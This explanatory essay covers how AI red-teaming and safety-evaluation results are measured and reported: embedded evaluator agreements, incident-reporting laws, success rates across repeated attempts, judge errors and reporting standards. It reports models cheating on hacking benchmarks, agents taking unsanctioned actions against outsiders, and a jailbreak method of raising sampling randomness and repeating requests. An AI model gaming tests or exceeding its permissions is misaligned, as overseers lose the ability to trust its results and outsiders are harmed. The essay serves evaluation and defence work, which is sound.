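On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask these evaluators to delay publication as well as to redact information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. The nonprofit has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. It takes no payment and controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance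 and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also may not publish any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so it can't warn the public about a model until OpenAI has released it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can use its authority over the company to act on them, but nobody outside OpenAI's governance will receive them.

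Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of this arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This helps keep rumors out of print, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an inconvenient remark by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

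Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the program falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

A right to say that something is missing from a report helps readers decide how far to trust its conclusions, and it makes a company that removes too much look bad. But readers still can't judge the evidence. Someone independent of the company has to see the full report to do that, and a parliamentary committee or a regulator would be a natural choice.

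### What companies must report by law

Companies have firmer deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, large developers there will have 72 hours to report incidents and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

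These deadlines are compatible with a 90-day wait before publication, because the early reports go to officials rather than the public. An official who hears of a flaw within three days can warn a hospital or a power company, and the public notice can still wait for a fix. The laws don't require the developer to publish the flaw, so early reporting doesn't have to help attackers.

But the laws cover very little of what red-teamers find. California's definition includes deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether an event like it would count.

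The leaking birthday greetings clearly would not. Neither law requires the shopper to report them or sets a deadline for the developer to respond if she does.

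## What a report must contain for its numbers to mean anything

The shopper who found the leaking discount codes reported her exact request, the number of attempts and the number of leaks. Published red-teaming results often include less, sometimes only an attack success rate such as 3%. That rate could be low because the model is safe, or because the testers asked for the wrong things, gave up early or overlooked half the harmful answers.

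### Attempts

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research, explains that a published success rate is usually a share of requests rather than attempts. Researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each request. In one comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method got 392 answers to each request and needed only one to comply, while the older method got a single answer.

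If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues measured how much an attacker can achieve without rewording a request. They turned up the randomness setting of an older Meta model, which makes its answers vary more, and sent it each harmful request 50 times. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests, a result that depends on both the setting and the repetition. An earlier study had tested 17 elaborate methods on the same model, with about 50 tries per request, and the best method had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures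 are only roughly comparable.

An average rate is not enough for this calculation, because a model may be more likely to comply with some requests than others. Suppose two models each comply on 1% of single attempts. The first has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. An attacker who tries every request 100 times will succeed with about 63% of the requests on the first model but only 1% on the second.

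Attempts may not be independent either. A tester who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. A developer who closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests makes later attempts much harder, so a report should state whether such rules applied during the test.

Even when every attack fails, the number of attempts limits what the result can show. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. So 100 failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

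Some testers report a price instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker must spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price reflects the number of attempts, but it still depends on the testers' skill, and whether a model "held" depends on how much they spent before stopping.

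### Requests, safeguards and judges

Some of the "harmful" requests in published tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 that another team had written to represent violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and answering the other seven arguably would. The original team had reported success rates above 80% on these ten for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy.

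The meaning of a low rate also depends on which safeguards were on. With the filters off, it suggests that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. With the filters on, the model may still be able to do the task and could help anyone who gets past them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists reporting only the results obtained with safeguards on as one way a model can appear less dangerous than it is.

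Someone must also judge which answers count as successes, and in large tests the judge is usually another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. This can happen even if both systems give harmful answers half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each.

- On system A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%.
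- On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

One team noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Testers should therefore check the judge's errors on each model separately.

A related problem is that a model can pass a test of ability without having the skill the test is meant to measure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes running 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and auditing every log. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. In the remaining 15.4% of runs, they passed by cheating, for instance by looking up a published solution. An earlier government audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark. Kouremetis compares that figure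 with 37.1%, but 37.1% is the share of passes that involved cheating, not the share of all runs. The comparable figure is 15.4%, which is still about 50 times the earlier one.

### What testers are told to look for

In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues measured how much the wording of red-teaming instructions matters. They started with five real sets of instructions, written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. An AI model rewrote each set for each of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the broad kind of harm, and the most detailed named one specific harm.

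The same AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and refined them against each of five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 for another AI model to judge.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Also names one specific harm | 17.3% |
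| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Gives examples | 21.7% |
| Gives no examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| Does not define harm | 18.7% |

The averages hide some larger differences. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, succeeded 13.9% of the time when they aimed at physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they aimed at one specific, severe physical harm. Two teams testing the same model for different harms could therefore reach very different conclusions about its safety. In the statistical analysis, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model.

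The results for examples and definitions are the weakest. Each original set of instructions either had them or did not, so Feffer and colleagues were comparing five texts that also differed in other ways, and running thousands more attacks would not fix that. Even with the model and the kind of harm included, the analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. The attackers were AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently.

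Replacing the attacker with a leading proprietary model raised success rates overall but left the main patterns in place. A report therefore needs to describe the attacker as well as the instructions. If a team tested only for bodily harm and found little, its report is not evidence that the model won't manipulate people.

### Ten runs in 122

In AISI's July hacking test, agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 4.5% to 14.4% (Wilson method).

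But in AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent. Runs that influence one another carry less information than the same number of independent runs, so the true interval is wider. If, purely as an illustration, the 122 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would be about 3% to 21%. To estimate the real equivalent number of independent runs, an analyst would need to know which agents could reach what earlier ones had left behind.

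A wider interval does not correct the 8.2% itself. That figure may be too high for agents working in isolation, because some of the later agents might have behaved if earlier ones had left nothing for them to use. But a test that kept agents apart could give too low a figure for a company that runs many agents on the same internet.

The 8.2% also combines seven models that behaved very differently.

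| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval, if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had tested Mythos 5 in half of the runs rather than about a third, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with the same models. These intervals account only for chance, not for the faulty prompts in some runs or the fact that the filters were off and the internet connection was open.

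### Reporting standards

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria. These cover the threat the test addresses, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people or another baseline scored, and what the developer concluded. Not every criterion applies to every test, since some are only for human grading and others only for automated grading.

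The most revealing criteria concern how developers reached their conclusion. Developers should disclose what result would have changed their minds and whether they recorded this beforehand. They should also disclose how long staff had to consider the results before the release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. A reader could then see if, for example, a company had reached its conclusion in two days despite an objection.

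STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a useless test. Its first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, although an appendix offers early guidance on uplift studies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, which were written before the standard existed.

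Reports on agent tests need further information. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a standard based on what evaluations and incident reports commonly omit. It found 17 different units for an "attempt". The results of 79 evaluations did not distinguish agents that ran out of time or budget from agents that failed. Only 23 evaluations recorded harmful actions that a barrier had blocked. Without such records, a reader cannot tell a well-behaved agent from one that tried to misbehave but was blocked.

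Existing benchmarks would need substantial work to meet such standards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a 37-item checklist to the AIR 2024 benchmark, which fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. One of its weak points was how it reported uncertainty.

Combining these standards with the problems described above, a report on a red-teaming exercise should state

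- which harm and what kind of abuser the test concerned, and what result would have changed the conclusion;
- how many requests or tasks there were, who wrote them, and who checked that complying would do harm;
- the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the tools the system could use;
- the testers' skills, instructions, hours and budget;
- what counted as one attempt, how many attempts each request got, and how the testers treated runs that ended early;
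- who or what judged the results, and how often the judge was wrong on each model;
- the raw counts, an interval, and whether one run could affect another;
- how people, older models or existing tools did on the same task;
- every test that found nothing, and every harmful action that a barrier blocked;
- what kind of material is missing from the report, who removed it, and who outside the company has seen it;
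- who paid, who chose the testers, what other business they do with the developer, and who could delay or stop publication;
- any disagreement about what the results mean.

The testers' hours and budget matter most when the testers find nothing. A student who finds no flaw in an afternoon may have missed many, but if ten specialists find none in a month, that is real evidence that flaws are hard to find.

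### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and it meets several items on the list. The company promises to publish every result, explains what each rate measures, keeps a dated log of changes and lets anyone reuse the data. But not every model has results for every benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 and Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a short report may leave out a model's worst area.

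In one benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios, with every variant repeated five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. One cheating run in 125 is 0.8%, and if the runs were independent, the interval would be about 0.1% to 4.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The intervals overlap, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5, but strong evidence that both cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

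Even 125 runs may overstate the sample size, because five repeats of one scenario tend to turn out alike. For judging how a model would behave on other tasks, the sample size is closer to 25. The tracker's front page gives the rates without intervals, which makes small differences between them look more certain than they are.

For chemical misuse, the tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, about four times as high. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon, which is less than twice as high. Under those assumptions, neither model would be safe from a patient attacker unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

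Readers can easily lose track of whether a success rate is per attempt or per set of attempts. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", but 94.3% of 15 is about 14.1, which isn't a whole number of attempts. The figure is presumably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If so, the rate per attempt would be about 17%, assuming each attempt has the same, independent chance of success.

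Some figures from Gray Swan's public competitions show how much results depend on the tester. In one set of results covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% is therefore not the success rate of a typical participant or a skilled one. It also counts each message as an attempt, and would probably be higher if an attempt were a whole conversation.

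Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private tests to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks while ranking Nvidia's models. None of this shows bias, and Nvidia's poor result on one test is some evidence against it. But the report should show next to each score whether the developer is a Gray Swan customer or partner.

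Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This also keeps dangerous requests away from the public, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the requests are harmful.

### When the details are dangerous

Most of the checklist is harmless to publish. An attacker gains nothing from a judge's error rate, the number of runs or the funder's name. The exact requests, the harmful answers and the techniques that worked are the difficult part, because readers need them to check the test and an attacker could copy them.

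McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The third party should state whether it read the requests, whether it checked a sample of the judge's decisions, and whether the missing details would change the conclusion, because readers learn little from a statement that says only that it "reviewed" the test.

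Testers can also describe what they withhold. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a team unable to publish its instructions should still report their length, the harms they name, and whether they include examples or definitions. They kept their own raw attacks private and shortened the examples they printed, but offered the full set to researchers and the developers' safety teams.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends publishing a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for future tests. After someone found a loophole in a coding test called SWE-bench, outsiders used its public logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the scores. Evaluators who cannot share their logs can still publish the test settings and explain how they searched the logs for cheating.

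Publishing a success rate could sometimes help an attacker. Gray Swan named Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest model to break in its November competition, at 11.4% per attempt. That result helps businesses choose a safer model, but it also helps attackers pick a target. Still, publishing the rate gives away little, because an attacker who tried the model 20 times would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once anyway, if attempts were independent. A table of which techniques worked best would save the attacker much more effort, so it should go only to the developer and whoever independently checks the test.
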